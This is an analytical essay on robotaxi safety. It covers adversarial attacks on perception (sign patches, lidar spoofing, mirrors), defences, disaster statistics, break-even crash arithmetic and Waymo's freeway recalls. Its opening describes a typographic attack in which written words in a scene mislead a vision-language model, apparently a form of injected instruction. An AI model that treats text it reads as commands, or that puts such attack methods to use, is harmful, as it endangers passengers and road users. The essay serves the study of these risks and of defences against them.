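Written words are a newer means of attack, because some driving systems now include models trained on both language and images. Such a model learns to connect pictures with text, so it may give the words in a scene more weight than the object they appear on. In 2021 OpenAI researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and their CLIP model classified the apple as an iPod. The equivalent on the road would be a sign whose wording the model takes as an instruction or a true description of the scene.

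The harm a misleading sign could do depends on what the language model controls. A separate layer checks each path that a Waymo plans, so a false sign might send the car the wrong way more easily than it could make it hit someone. A car driven by a single end-to-end network might have no such check. The survey by Zhang and colleagues excludes both end-to-end driving and systems built on large general-purpose models, so its conclusions may not apply to the newest designs.

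### From one image to a moving car

A pattern that fools a network in a single photograph may fail on the road because the camera's view keeps changing. A sign looks six times as wide from 10 metres as from 60, and its angle and lighting change as the car approaches. Attack designers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. Patterns that work under these changing conditions usually have to be stronger than those added directly to a digital image, and Ji and colleagues point out that stronger patches are easier for people to notice. A patch also has to stay in place until the target vehicle arrives.

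An attack must usually also keep working over many scans, because tracking software can keep following an object through a few missed detections. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 30 scans in three seconds. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding a car from each scan, independently of the others, it would hide the car from all 30 only about 4% of the time. Consecutive scans are similar, so the real chance would be higher, but a high success rate per frame can still be a poor guide to what the self-driving vehicle will do. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on trajectory prediction that was much harder to sustain over six frames than to achieve in one.

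An attacker trying to cause an emergency stop must also make the false object seem close, but nearby objects produce dense, detailed lidar data that are hard to imitate. Zhang and colleagues judge it difficult to fake an object less than 5 metres from a modern lidar.

### The experiments closest to real use

Three papers test attacks in conditions nearer to ordinary driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested patches against cars that the public can buy. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) aimed lasers at the lidar of a moving car. Both teams presented their work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025. The third paper, *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors. Autoware, an open-source driving software,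 appears in two of the three papers.

| Test | Vehicle or sensor | Conditions | Result | Did the car's behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding signs (Wang and colleagues) | Four car models with driver assistance | Stop and 25 mph signs; patches designed on public models | 2 of 30 combinations worked (6.67%) | Not measured; success meant that the sign failed to appear on the car's display |
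| Erasing objects at speed (Sato and colleagues) | Lidar on a moving car | 60 km/h; laser aimed from up to 110 m | At least 96% success until the car was 20 m away | Not measured in this test |
| Erasing an object from a self-driving car's view (Sato and colleagues) | PIXKIT experimental vehicle with one model of lidar, running Autoware | 5 km/h, at night, on a private road | The car failed to detect an SUV-sized object | Yes, it crashed into a mock car |
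| Creating an object with mirrors (*Seeing is Deceiving*) | Kia Soul EV with an Ouster lidar, running Autoware | 8 km/h, in a parking lot | False points in every trial; the detector reported a "car" with up to 74% confidence | Yes, it stopped |
| Hiding a traffic cone with a mirror (*Seeing is Deceiving*) | The same car and lidar | Car stationary, cone 4 m ahead | The cone vanished at every angle tested | Not tested |

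The sign tests are the best evidence on whether published attacks transfer to commercial products. Wang and colleagues attacked the systems without being able to inspect their software, as an outsider would. The four cars were from America's 15 best-selling brands, and the researchers estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. The attacks' average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The team's versions of the patches did about as well on academic models as the originals had, or better, so careless copying doesn't explain the drop.

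Memory seems to be a large part of the explanation. Once one of these cars detected a sign, it remembered the sign's type and position until it had driven past. Suppose the car has n opportunities to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each independently with probability q. A hiding attack must succeed every time, so it works overall with probability qⁿ. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so it works overall with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 opportunities, a hiding attack that succeeds on 90% of single frames works overall about 12% of the time, while an appearing attack that succeeds on only 10% of single frames works about 88% of the time.

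When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the network. But their tests on commercial cars covered only hiding attacks, so the low overall rate is not evidence that false signs would also fail.

The 6.67% is also an average of extremes, since attacks worked every time in two of the combinations tested and failed completely in the rest. For one of the two that worked, the attack's original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Someone attacking a random car on an American street would probably fail. But a robotaxi fleet may consist largely of one model running one version of the software,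 and we can't tell from an average over four unrelated cars whether that fleet would be one of the exceptions.

A robotaxi's stored map is another safeguard, because it may already include a permanent stop sign that an attacker hides from the camera. The map helps less with temporary signs at roadworks, where robotaxis have had trouble even without an attacker.

The lidar results are more worrying because they include a crash. The laser works at up to 110 metres, and a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake. The car covers the 90 metres in between in about 5.4 seconds. If an obstacle were missing from the lidar data throughout, a car that relied on lidar alone would detect it too late to stop. But Sato and colleagues tested speed and driving behaviour separately. The fast test measured only whether objects disappeared from perception, and the crash happened at 5 km/h.

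Sato and colleagues also made a stronger version of the attack for lidars that mark their own pulses. It succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. Based on the paper's braking distance, a car that detected the obstacle at 40 metres would still have about 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to react. Both versions require a clear line of sight, and the paper assumes a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

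The mirror study shows that an attacker can affect driving with false data created without a laser, but it provides less evidence about crashes. The Kia's main object detector used lidar alone, so a camera could not easily have corrected the mistake. In every successful test with the driving software in control, the car stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there. Collisions happened only in simulation, where a second car with simple car-following software hit the first car after the first braked from about 25 km/h. Whether a real following driver would hit the car depends on that driver's speed, distance and attention.

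### What tracking, fusion and planning prevent

Sceptics argue that these experiments leave out most of the car. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and other robots, and traced how each false reading would have to pass through perception, prediction and planning to cause harm. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combined sensors. A robotaxi whose lidar misses a pedestrian may still brake if its camera detects them.

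Practical software also differs from the chains of research models that many papers attack. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, uses a vulnerable prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mostly on the lanes. It also doesn't predict the path of an object that isn't moving, so the trick with the parked car would probably fail against it. Both features would block an attack that seemed to work on a simpler system, though neither exists mainly for security.

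A second review, *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), treats the same lack of testing as a warning. It covers 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025 and groups the attacks into 20 methods. Only 15 of the studies include real-world tests, and only 7 examine attacks on sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues say that researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without checking whether it works. The two reviews cover some of the same papers, so their agreement about the lack of testing isn't independent confirmation.

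The sceptics are right that an attack's high success rate against a detector can't be read as a crash rate. Wang and colleagues' sign tests are especially convincing because Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both those tests and the lidar experiments, and researchers who build attacks have little reason to exaggerate how often attacks fail.

But we can't conclude that a robotaxi would pass a test that hasn't been run. Some later stages of processing can also make an error worse. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second, which made a tracker lose the car's history. In another test, delaying the lidar data by one second caused a fusion system to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Neither test involved a car on the road, and the researchers present both as proofs of concept.

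An attack with a low success rate can also matter if it is easy to repeat. If an altered sign fooled only one robotaxi in 100 and ten passed it every hour, it would fool two or three a day. Most of those might only brake briefly, but an attacker who didn't care which car was affected could wait for one that did something worse.

### Defences and the attacks designed around them

Cross-checking sensors is the most obvious defence, but the car needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose it has only a camera and a lidar. If it brakes whenever either detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking means the attacker must fool both to stop the car, but can then hide a real obstacle by fooling just one.

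Adding radar allows a majority vote, so the attacker has to fool two sensors out of three. Real fusion software weighs evidence in more complicated ways, but it has the same trade-off. In fog, the car relies mostly on radar, so the vote is less useful and an attack that fails on a clear day might succeed.

For a car carrying passengers, braking for a possible obstacle is usually safer than driving into it, so a perception attack is more likely to cause a false stop than a high-speed collision. A false stop can still hurt people if traffic is close behind, and it can block an ambulance. If a driving system stopped whenever its sensor readings conflicted, attackers could easily obstruct a street.

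Lidar makers have added defences inside the sensor. Some lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that an attacker can't predict it. Others use pulse fingerprinting, accepting only echoes with their own timing pattern. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop nearby lidars interfering with one another, but it also blocks many false signals. The stronger attack by Sato and colleagues still removed at least 96% of the points in the area it targeted. A more elaborate fingerprint could be harder to defeat, but it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes and leave less power for detecting distant objects.

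A thermal camera can expose some mirror attacks because it detects heat. In the tests in *Seeing is Deceiving*, a mirror hiding a cone showed up as a cool rectangle against the warmer road, and the spot where lidar had falsely detected a car was no warmer than its surroundings. Hot weather can reduce this contrast, and rain or dirt can cover the lens. Thermal cameras also have low resolution, so they may miss a small or distant mirror.

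Software can check whether a detected object behaves plausibly over time, since a real car doesn't appear from nowhere, turn into a motorcycle and vanish. Engineers can also train networks on adversarial examples, which makes known attacks less effective but rarely guarantees protection against new ones. Nearby cars could compare what they detect, because deceiving several vehicles with different views is harder than deceiving one, but this would require reliable communication and some protection against false reports.

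Several research teams have designed attacks to get past fusion. Zhang and colleagues describe one object that misled camera and lidar at the same time. In another attack, researchers altered only the lidar data, but in a region where lidar would dominate the combined result. These attacks show that adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee that a system is secure.

Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack on camera and lidar. They added a picture of a pedestrian to recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, without projecting anything at a real sensor. They report that such an attack could create a convincing false pedestrian, but estimate that an attacker would have to synchronise the two deceptions to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 60 km/h moves 17 to 83 centimetres in that time, so a larger error could make the false pedestrian appear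 in different places to the camera and the lidar. Distance, sunlight and camera filters would also make a physical attack harder, and the researchers don't claim that it would work on the road.

The evidence better supports the conclusion that fusion makes attacks harder by an unknown amount. Measuring that amount requires testing the whole vehicle, because tests of individual sensors don't show the effect of combining them. An operator could let outside researchers attack a complete robotaxi on a closed track and publish how often the car crashed, stopped or was unaffected.

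### Deliberate interference with robotaxis in service

None of the experiments in the table targeted a robotaxi carrying passengers. The two reviews can't show how often criminals attempt such attacks, because the reviews cover research papers, and an attacker who wanted to avoid arrest would have no reason to publish one.

A successful attack might also be hard to recognise. A robotaxi that brakes for a false obstacle looks much like one that brakes because of a software fault, and if there is no collision, the event may never appear in crash statistics. In the recorded sensor data, a dense cluster of lidar points where the camera and radar show nothing would be suspicious, especially if several cars recorded it on the same stretch of road. Operators hold those records, so a lack of public cases would be only weak evidence that attacks don't happen.

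People have interfered with driverless cars by simpler means. In July 2023 a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to place traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which left the cars stuck until someone removed the cones. In February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown broke the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025.

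An attacker can stop a robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet or a crowd around it, without feeding it false data. The cone is real, and refusing to drive with it there is reasonable. The car also detects the people correctly and shouldn't push through them. Both attacks rely on the car's caution, so better perception would do little to prevent them. A human driver can remove a cone in seconds, and a passenger or passer-by may do the same for a robotaxi. A crowd is much more dangerous for passengers because the car may have no safe way out.

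Low-technology interference is also more predictable than a perception attack. Someone using a laser has to hit a small moving target and defeat any checks the car makes, and may not know whether the attempt worked, whereas someone using a cone can see the result immediately. A protester or vandal who wants to stop one car therefore has little reason to choose the laser.

### What a terrorist would gain

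A terrorist would gain little from most of the attacks described so far. A false obstacle usually makes one car stop. Hiding a real obstacle might cause a crash, but the attacker would need the right car, obstacle and moment, and the car's other sensors might still prevent the crash. Terrorists have simpler ways to hurt people that don't depend on an unfamiliar driving system making a mistake.

A perception attack has some features that might attract an attacker. It could look like an accident at first, which would delay the investigation and damage trust in every robotaxi. The attacker wouldn't need to enter the car or break into the company's computers. Fear of invisible interference could also spread further than the physical damage. These possible motives are reasons to take the threat seriously, but they don't show that anyone has a working method.

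Autonomous cars blocking rescuers during another emergency is a more plausible danger than a mass-casualty crash. After the Austin shooting, a Waymo blocked an ambulance without anyone having deceived its sensors. An attacker could delay rescuers in the same way by stopping a few cars, without advanced equipment. Operators can reduce the harm from both accidental and deliberate obstruction by giving emergency crews a quick way to move a stopped car.

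A roadside deception such as a laser affects only the cars that pass it, so it could not stop a whole fleet at once. One account attributes the Wuhan outage to an unauthorised order. If that is correct, someone with access to a company's command system can halt about 100 cars across a city. A terrorist seeking disruption on that scale would gain more from attacking the operator's network than from deceiving its cars' perception. Measures that protect perception do not necessarily protect the network, or vice versa.

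### One pattern and a whole fleet

The cars in a fleet run the same software, so a pattern that reliably deceives one will probably deceive others that see it from a similar angle in similar light. The attacker does not need to design a new pattern for each car.

A low average success rate in the laboratory can understate the risk, because an attacker can choose which pattern to use. If 999 of 1,000 patterns fail, the average success rate is 0.1%, but the attacker can use only the one that works. Attackers can ride in robotaxis and watch them from the pavement, which could help them check whether a pattern has any effect. A city with several operators may be less exposed to one pattern than a city with a single fleet, because Wang and colleagues found that success against one commercial system usually didn't carry over to another.

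A pattern on a sign affects cars as they pass, so it is unlikely to affect every car at once, whereas a blackout can. If ten robotaxis an hour pass the sign and the operator takes three hours to notice the problem and reroute its cars, 30 cars will encounter the pattern. Copies at 20 similar junctions would raise the total to 600. Cutting the response time to six minutes would reduce that total to 20.

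Because the cars share software and communications, the first one to brake for no visible reason can report the location, and the company can tell the rest of the fleet to avoid it long before engineers understand the fault. This works only if the first few failures are mild and somebody recognises them. If the first car hits a person it should have detected, a quick warning comes too late for that person, although it protects the next car's passengers.

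## How human drivers fare in disasters, and how the harms add up

Human drivers also enter floodwater, a comparison that videos of robotaxis in floods rarely include. Floods in the United States killed an average of 52 people a year in vehicles from 2021 to 2025. The National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026) lists 66 vehicle deaths among 230 flood deaths in 2025, and its *2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2025) lists 34 among 145 in 2024. Butler Eagle's *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities*, which uses the same agency's data, reports 79 deaths while driving in 2021, 39 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

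The share of flood victims who die in vehicles depends on the year's worst flood. Texas had 144 flood deaths in 2025, and 78 of the victims were camping or at home. In the rest of the country, 46 of 86 victims were in vehicles. *Analysis of Flood Fatalities in the United States, 1959–2019* (2021) covers 6,478 deaths over 61 years. The circumstances are known for only 59% of these deaths, and vehicles account for 57.8% of that group, or about 2,200 people.

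### Why people drive into water

The 1959–2019 study concludes that over 86% of victims with known circumstances drove or walked into the water on purpose. That figure is probably too high, because "vehicle" in the Weather Service's records means where somebody died, and a flood can also overtake a car on a dry road. But many drivers do choose to enter floodwater. The Concord Monitor cites a Weather Service meteorologist's list of 595 flood deaths since 2011, in which 61% died in vehicles, often after driving around barriers or ignoring warning signs.

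Some of these drivers misjudge the water's depth and speed, which is also hard for a driving system. Others have motives that a driving system lacks. The 1959–2019 study cites Australian research that found people's willingness to drive through floodwater depended partly on fear of being stranded, pressure from others and the sight of other cars crossing.

People also make mistakes after the car enters the water. Victims are usually conscious and could often get out, according to *Public knowledge, attitudes and practices of vehicle submersion incidents*, but some freeze, phone the emergency services or stay in the car to wait for rescue. A robotaxi could make this worse by telling passengers to stay inside, as one did during San Francisco's November flood. That is reasonable advice in shallow water with traffic passing, but a passenger who followed it in deep water could drown. A passenger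 waiting for remote staff to answer may also miss the short time when the doors or windows still open.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 52 deaths is one for every 63 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.004 such deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Going that far without a drowning is therefore no evidence that Waymo handles floods as well as people do. A single drowning would put its rate more than 200 times above the national one.

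The national rate is too low a benchmark for Waymo, though, because its cars drive in San Antonio, Dallas and Austin. The counties containing those cities (Bexar, Dallas and Travis) had 75, 69 and 60 flood deaths between 1959 and 2019, among the highest counts in the country. A fair comparison would also need to count the same kind of event for Waymo and for human drivers. The Waymo that floodwater swept away in San Antonio was empty, and the death figures leave out every human driver who entered a flood and survived.

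### Dark traffic lights

Blackouts have affected human drivers differently in different places. In *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, Harding, Tarr and colleagues studied the autumn of 2019, when Californian utilities deliberately cut the power to stop their lines from starting wildfires. They expected more crashes, but found no increase when they compared 104,627 crashes across the state's 58 counties over 77 days. On days when a county had the most customers without power, it had 7% fewer crashes than on days without a shutoff (95% confidence interval: 2% to 12% fewer).

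The utilities had to warn their customers, so many people may have stayed at home. Some traffic lights had backup batteries, which often last four to eight hours. Daily mileage wasn't available for most roads, so Harding and colleagues measured crashes per resident. Less driving could therefore have hidden a higher crash rate per mile. They tried adjusting for mileage with freeway traffic data and still found no increase, but freeways don't have traffic lights.

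Houston had not prepared in that way when Hurricane Beryl cut its power in July 2024. Houston Landing's *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl* used state records to show that crashes at traffic lights rose from about 62 a day to 104 in the following week, and the number of people injured in them from 34 a day to 48. The police had asked residents to stay off the roads, so the rise per mile may have been steeper. Storm damage may explain some of the increase. Even so, Houston is the better guide to San Francisco's blackout, which also came without warning.

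*Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems* (Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues, 2009) examined five years of crashes at dark traffic signals in New York State and found that 77.7% were right-angle collisions, in which one vehicle hits the side of another. About 69% of the crashes at dark signals injured somebody. The University Transportation Research Center, which administered the project, gives a figure of 33% for crashes statewide. Police busy with a blackout may not record minor crashes, which would exaggerate the difference, but a driver who doesn't notice a dark signal may also hit another car at full speed.

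A car that treats dark signals as four-way stops should avoid most of these collisions if it detects the signal. Waymo's 7,000 crossings in San Francisco are too few to measure the advantage. Houston's public works department had to reset about 1,100 signals. If 10,000 vehicles a day crossed at each, the 42 extra crashes a day would be one per 260,000 crossings. Human drivers would therefore probably have had no extra crashes in 7,000 crossings either. The traffic figure is a guess, but the conclusion holds unless it is far too high.

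In San Francisco, the clearer difference between human drivers and robotaxis is the kind of harm they cause. When traffic lights fail, some people drive through without looking and hit someone, whereas the robotaxis waited for advice and blocked the road. A city with only robotaxis might have fewer side-on collisions in a blackout but more delayed ambulances.

### Fog, smoke and wildfire

In October 2023, smoke from marsh fires mixed with fog on Interstate 55 in Louisiana. More than 150 vehicles crashed and at least seven people died. The drivers couldn't stop within the distance they could see. If visibility is 30 metres, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared must keep below about 25 mph. At 60 mph, the same driver needs about 112 metres to stop.

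A robotaxi could follow that speed limit more reliably than a person. It would still be in danger from drivers who exceeded the limit, and it could start the pile-up itself by stopping in its lane because of poor visibility. One advantage of a fleet is that the first car into the fog can warn the others to leave the road. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge which effect would be larger.

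Wildfires force too many people onto too few roads at once. When the Camp Fire reached Paradise, California, in November 2018, traffic jams trapped people on the way out. Some abandoned their cars and fled on foot, and several of the fire's 85 victims died in or near vehicles. During the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, drivers also left their cars in the road, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside so that fire engines could pass.

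So people obstruct emergency crews too, often for good reasons. An empty robotaxi in an evacuation route may be no worse than an abandoned car whose owner has taken the keys, and the robotaxi's operator can at least try to move it. But if the operator can't, and many of the fleet's cars stop along the same road, crews face the same kind of blockage that the bulldozer cleared in Los Angeles.

### Gestures, broken rules and advice from strangers

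In an emergency, human drivers can follow a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, mount a kerb to let an ambulance through, or drive across a lawn to escape flames. They can also wind down the window to hear a stranger's warning that the bridge ahead is gone. Driving systems can do some of this, such as following a firefighter's hand signals, but not every time.

Breaking a rule is harder to automate than following one because the system needs to know when the reason for the rule no longer applies. Lane directions prevent head-on collisions. If the police have closed the road to incoming cars, driving out in the opposite lane may be the safest choice, but the car's stored map still shows the old direction. A human driver can often tell that the lane is safe to use by seeing other drivers use it.

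The same flexibility also kills people, so there is no single human advantage in disasters that a driving system has to match. Drivers who go around a flood barrier are breaking a rule to avoid a delay, and some of those who follow other cars into the water are trusting strangers' judgment. Robotaxis might do better than people in floods because they respect barriers, but worse in wildfires for the same reason. An attacker could also exploit a car that accepted directions from anyone on the pavement.

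### When a disaster record cancels an everyday one

We can calculate how badly a driving system would have to perform in disasters to lose its overall advantage. Let the human crash rate in ordinary conditions be 1 and the system's be r. Let p be the share of miles driven in disasters, where people crash at rate H and the system at rate S.

- Human average: (1 − p) × 1 + p × H
- System average: (1 − p) × r + p × S

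Setting the two averages equal and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

S − H = (1 − p)(1 − r) / p

Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark, so r is 0.18. If one mile in 10,000 falls in a disaster (p = 0.0001), the system's disaster crash rate would have to exceed the human disaster rate by 0.9999 × 0.82 × 10,000, or about 8,200, times the ordinary human rate to cancel this advantage. At the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that is one extra injury crash for every 32 miles of disaster driving. The table shows how this threshold changes with p.

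| Share of miles in disasters | Excess needed to break even, in ordinary human crash rates | Disaster miles per extra injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 81 | 3,270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 819 | 324 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,199 | 32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81,999 | 3 |

One mile in 10,000 is a reasonable guess for blackouts. If all 829 Waymos that drove in San Francisco's blackout area had averaged 10 mph there for the six hours before the company suspended service, they would have covered about 50,000 miles, or one in every 5,400 miles of the fleet's lifetime total. The true distance was shorter, because some cars were in the area only part of the time and others were stuck.

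The human rate in disasters barely affects this calculation. Crashes at Houston's traffic lights rose by a factor of 1.7, so H might be 2, or 10 in a much worse disaster, and both are tiny compared with 8,200. The figures on floods and blackouts matter for judging whether robotaxis handle disasters worse than people do, but the everyday advantage is so large that robotaxis would still be safer overall even if they handled disasters far worse.

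The result is similar for floods. Suppose robotaxis replaced every human driver in the country and people drowned in them ten times as often. Floods would kill about 520 people a year in vehicles instead of 52. If robotaxis also halved the roughly 40,000 other road deaths each year, they would save about 20,000 lives a year.

### Harms that the sum leaves out

The formula gives every crash the same weight. If an average disaster crash is w times as bad as an ordinary one, the break-even excess falls by a factor of w. For example, if a car that sinks with its passengers counts as 100 ordinary injury crashes, the excess falls from 8,200 to 82, or one such crash for every 3,200 disaster miles. That crash rate is still very high, but engineers could miss a fault that severe if their cars had driven only a few hundred miles in floods.

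Blocked ambulances don't appear in the sum, because they can harm patients without a crash. The harm depends on how many patients wait, how long they wait, and how much each minute of delay hurts them. If, hypothetically, 20 patients each waited an extra five minutes, and each minute raised their risk of death by one percentage point, there would be one extra death on average. A traffic jam of human drivers would also delay some of those ambulances, so only the delay beyond that counts against the robotaxis.

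Attacks don't fit the formula either, because an attacker can choose both p and S. Counting attacks makes more sense than counting miles. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and avoids about 0.2 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, or about ten a quarter. Attacks that caused more than ten such crashes every quarter would outweigh that benefit. No attacks on that scale are publicly known.

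### One event that could cancel the gain

The break-even formula also treats crashes as separate events, each too small to affect the total much. But a shared failure can cause many crashes on the same evening. Waymo's record shows 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over 271.3 million miles. One fleet-wide event that caused 55 such crashes would cancel the whole gain from six years of driving.

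For the 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout area to cause 55 such crashes, one in 15 would have to hurt someone badly. The Wuhan outage stopped at least 100 robotaxis, and the police reported no injuries. An event that only stops the fleet is therefore unlikely to cause 55. A fault in moving cars, such as a bad software update that affected the brakes on freeways, could more plausibly do so.

How much such an event matters depends on how often it happens. At its present pace, Waymo avoids about 40 serious crashes a year. A disaster that caused 55 serious crashes would cancel that gain if it happened every 16 months. It would cancel about 14% of the gain if it happened once every ten years, and about 1% if it happened once a century.

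A larger fleet avoids more ordinary crashes but also has more cars that can fail together, so growth doesn't solve the problem. Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026, so avoiding 40 serious crashes a year means avoiding about one for every 95 cars. A shared failure would cancel that gain if it caused serious crashes in about 1% of the cars every year, or in about 11% once a decade. The percentages are the same for a fleet of 4,000 or 400,000, as long as one fault can still reach every car. Splitting a large fleet into groups that receive updates at different times would reduce the share of cars at risk.

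These numbers use Waymo's estimate of 55, but chance alone could put the real gain anywhere from 49 to 57. The estimate also counts deaths and serious injuries together, so a fleet-wide disaster that killed 55 people would outweigh a gain of 55, because some of that gain is injuries avoided rather than deaths.

### Whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

Suppose the totals were equal, with 55 people badly hurt in one evening instead of over six years. Many people would consider the single evening worse, partly for practical reasons. Fifty-five serious injuries can fill a city's trauma centres, so patients who would have survived on an ordinary day may die. If the cars also block the streets, ambulances reach everyone late. A careful count would include these additional harms without giving the disaster any special weight.

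A disaster can also provide evidence that scattered crashes don't. If 55 cars fail together, the operator has misunderstood its own system, and the next event may be larger, so it is sensible for people to become more worried about the fleet's future.

Disasters can also reduce trust in driverless cars. Cruise ended its driverless service after one badly handled crash. At the rate Waymo's cars now prevent serious crashes, keeping them off the road for two years after a disaster would lead to about 80 more, which is more than the disaster itself caused. This argument is a little circular, because it gives disasters more weight on the grounds that other people do. But the later crashes would be real, so a regulator can't ignore the public's reaction just because it seems excessive.

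One argument against giving deaths in disasters extra weight is that someone who dies alone at a junction loses as much as someone who dies with 54 others, and their family may get less help. Everyday deaths also attract little attention, so people already tend to undercount them. A rule that gives disasters more weight could make that worse.

Following such a rule can also mean choosing the option that kills more people. Imagine a city where human drivers kill about 100 people a year. Robotaxis would end those deaths but bring a 1% chance each year of a disaster killing 5,000, which is 50 deaths a year on average. If everyone faces the same risk, each person is half as likely to die with the robotaxis. Suppose the city counts an event with N deaths as N^1.2. The robotaxis' average becomes 0.01 × 5,000^1.2, or about 275, while the 100 separate deaths still count as 100. The city would keep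 its human drivers, and on average 50 more people would die each year than with robotaxis.

The power of 1.2 is mild compared with Dutch guidance on hazardous installations, which has used the equivalent of a power of 2. Under that guidance, an accident that kills 100 people has to be 100 times rarer than one that kills 10. Even with a power of 1.2, one event with 28 serious crashes would cancel Waymo's gain of 55.

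Counting the full hospitals, delayed ambulances and likely loss of service seems better than choosing a power. It captures most of what makes a large disaster worse, and people can dispute each estimate. But adding up individual injuries may miss the harm done when a disaster destroys a family or a neighbourhood, including the people who would have looked after the survivors.

### The cost of waiting

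In 2016 Mark Rosekind, who then headed NHTSA, asked how many lives the country would lose while it waited for perfect cars. A year later, the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good*, which compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they used 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved.

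Waiting to release autonomous vehicles never led to fewer long-term deaths under any of the conditions studied. At best the totals were similar, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

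If driverless cars that are 10% safer than people did a tenth of all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent 400 deaths annually. Keeping them off the road for ten years would result in 4,000 more deaths. Early release can also help the cars improve sooner, and the benefit grows as they take over more of the driving.

Judging by its reported crash rates, Waymo no longer faces the choice that Kalra and Groves studied. People who want proof that Waymo is safe in blackouts, floods and attacks generally aren't asking for safer everyday driving, and they can't use a model of crash rates to decide whether that proof is worth waiting for.

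Keeping Waymo's cars off the road for six months would mean about 310 more injury crashes, including about 20 with serious injury or death, if people drove the same miles instead. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the expected harm from disasters by more than that. For example, cutting the chance of an event with 200 serious crashes from 12% to 2% would prevent 20 on average, which would only offset the serious crashes caused by the delay. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but someone who argues for a six-month delay should be prepared to defend numbers of roughly this size.

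A city can also restrict robotaxis only in conditions it considers risky. If one mile in 10,000 is driven during a disaster, keeping robotaxis off the road for those miles loses almost none of their everyday benefit. This works only for hazards that come with enough warning.

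## Whether retraining, simulation and recalls fix rare failures

When a robotaxi makes a mistake, engineers can send a correction to every car in the fleet. People who trust the everyday crash record expect such corrections to eliminate rare failures over time. Philip Koopman and others who want proof beyond that record expect the next failure to differ too much from the last for the correction to cover it. Freeway construction zones are the best public test of these expectations because Waymo has corrected this kind of failure several times.

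### A year of freeway closures

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, warned that construction and police activity can differ on freeways and that crashes there are more severe.

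On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better information about closures. On 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. The dates come from the amended recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA in July.

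In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride through a construction zone that month. He said the car sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and decided on 8 June to recall the software of 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be in a construction zone. Waymo began the update on 16 June and finished it on 29 June. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

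The incursions began again in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the later recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The cars had misread lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

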